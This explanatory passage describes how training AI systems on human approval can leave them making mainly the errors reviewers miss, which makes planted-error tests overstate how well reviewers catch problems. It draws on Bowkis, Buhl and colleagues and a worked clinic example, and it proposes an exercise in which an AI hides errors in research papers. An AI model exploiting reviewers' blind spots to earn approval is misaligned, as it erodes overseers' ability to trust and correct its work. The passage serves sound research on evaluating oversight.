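### Errors shaped by human approval

Planted errors may be systematically easier to catch than natural ones because of how developers train AI systems. Developers often have people rate a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the raters approve. This discourages mistakes the raters notice, but the model may keep making the ones they miss and may even get good ratings for them.

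Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI systems that do research on AI safety. They expect such training to concentrate the remaining errors among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an AI system running a test might give a file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test, which a person would be unlikely to do.

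The effect could be large. In the earlier example, doctors caught 90% of a model's 100 easy errors and 20% of its 100 hard ones, or 55% overall. If training removes every error that equally good raters catch, 10 easy errors and 80 hard ones remain. The doctors will catch about 9 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, or 28% overall. Patients are still better off, because 65 errors get past the doctors instead of 90. But a test made from the old mixture would still give a catch rate of 55%, almost twice the true rate.

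Real training is less tidy than this and may also remove some of the hard errors, for instance when a model learns a general rule about checking the medication list. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success, and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many errors in replies to patients aren't like that, because a doctor who looks at the medication list can see that ibuprofen is wrong.

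A test with planted errors can still reveal poor checking. If a doctor regularly approves ibuprofen for patients whose medication lists include warfarin, the doctor isn't reading the lists and will also miss subtler errors that depend on them. A low score is good evidence of a problem if the labels are right and the doctor knows the medicine. A high score is weaker evidence of safety, because the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody knew how to plant.

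The clinic can reduce this gap by including natural errors that doctors often miss, but it can't include errors that no one can recognise. For AI safety research, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that the tester knows the right answer and the reviewer doesn't. They also suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The exercise would record which kinds of error reviewers miss with each review method.
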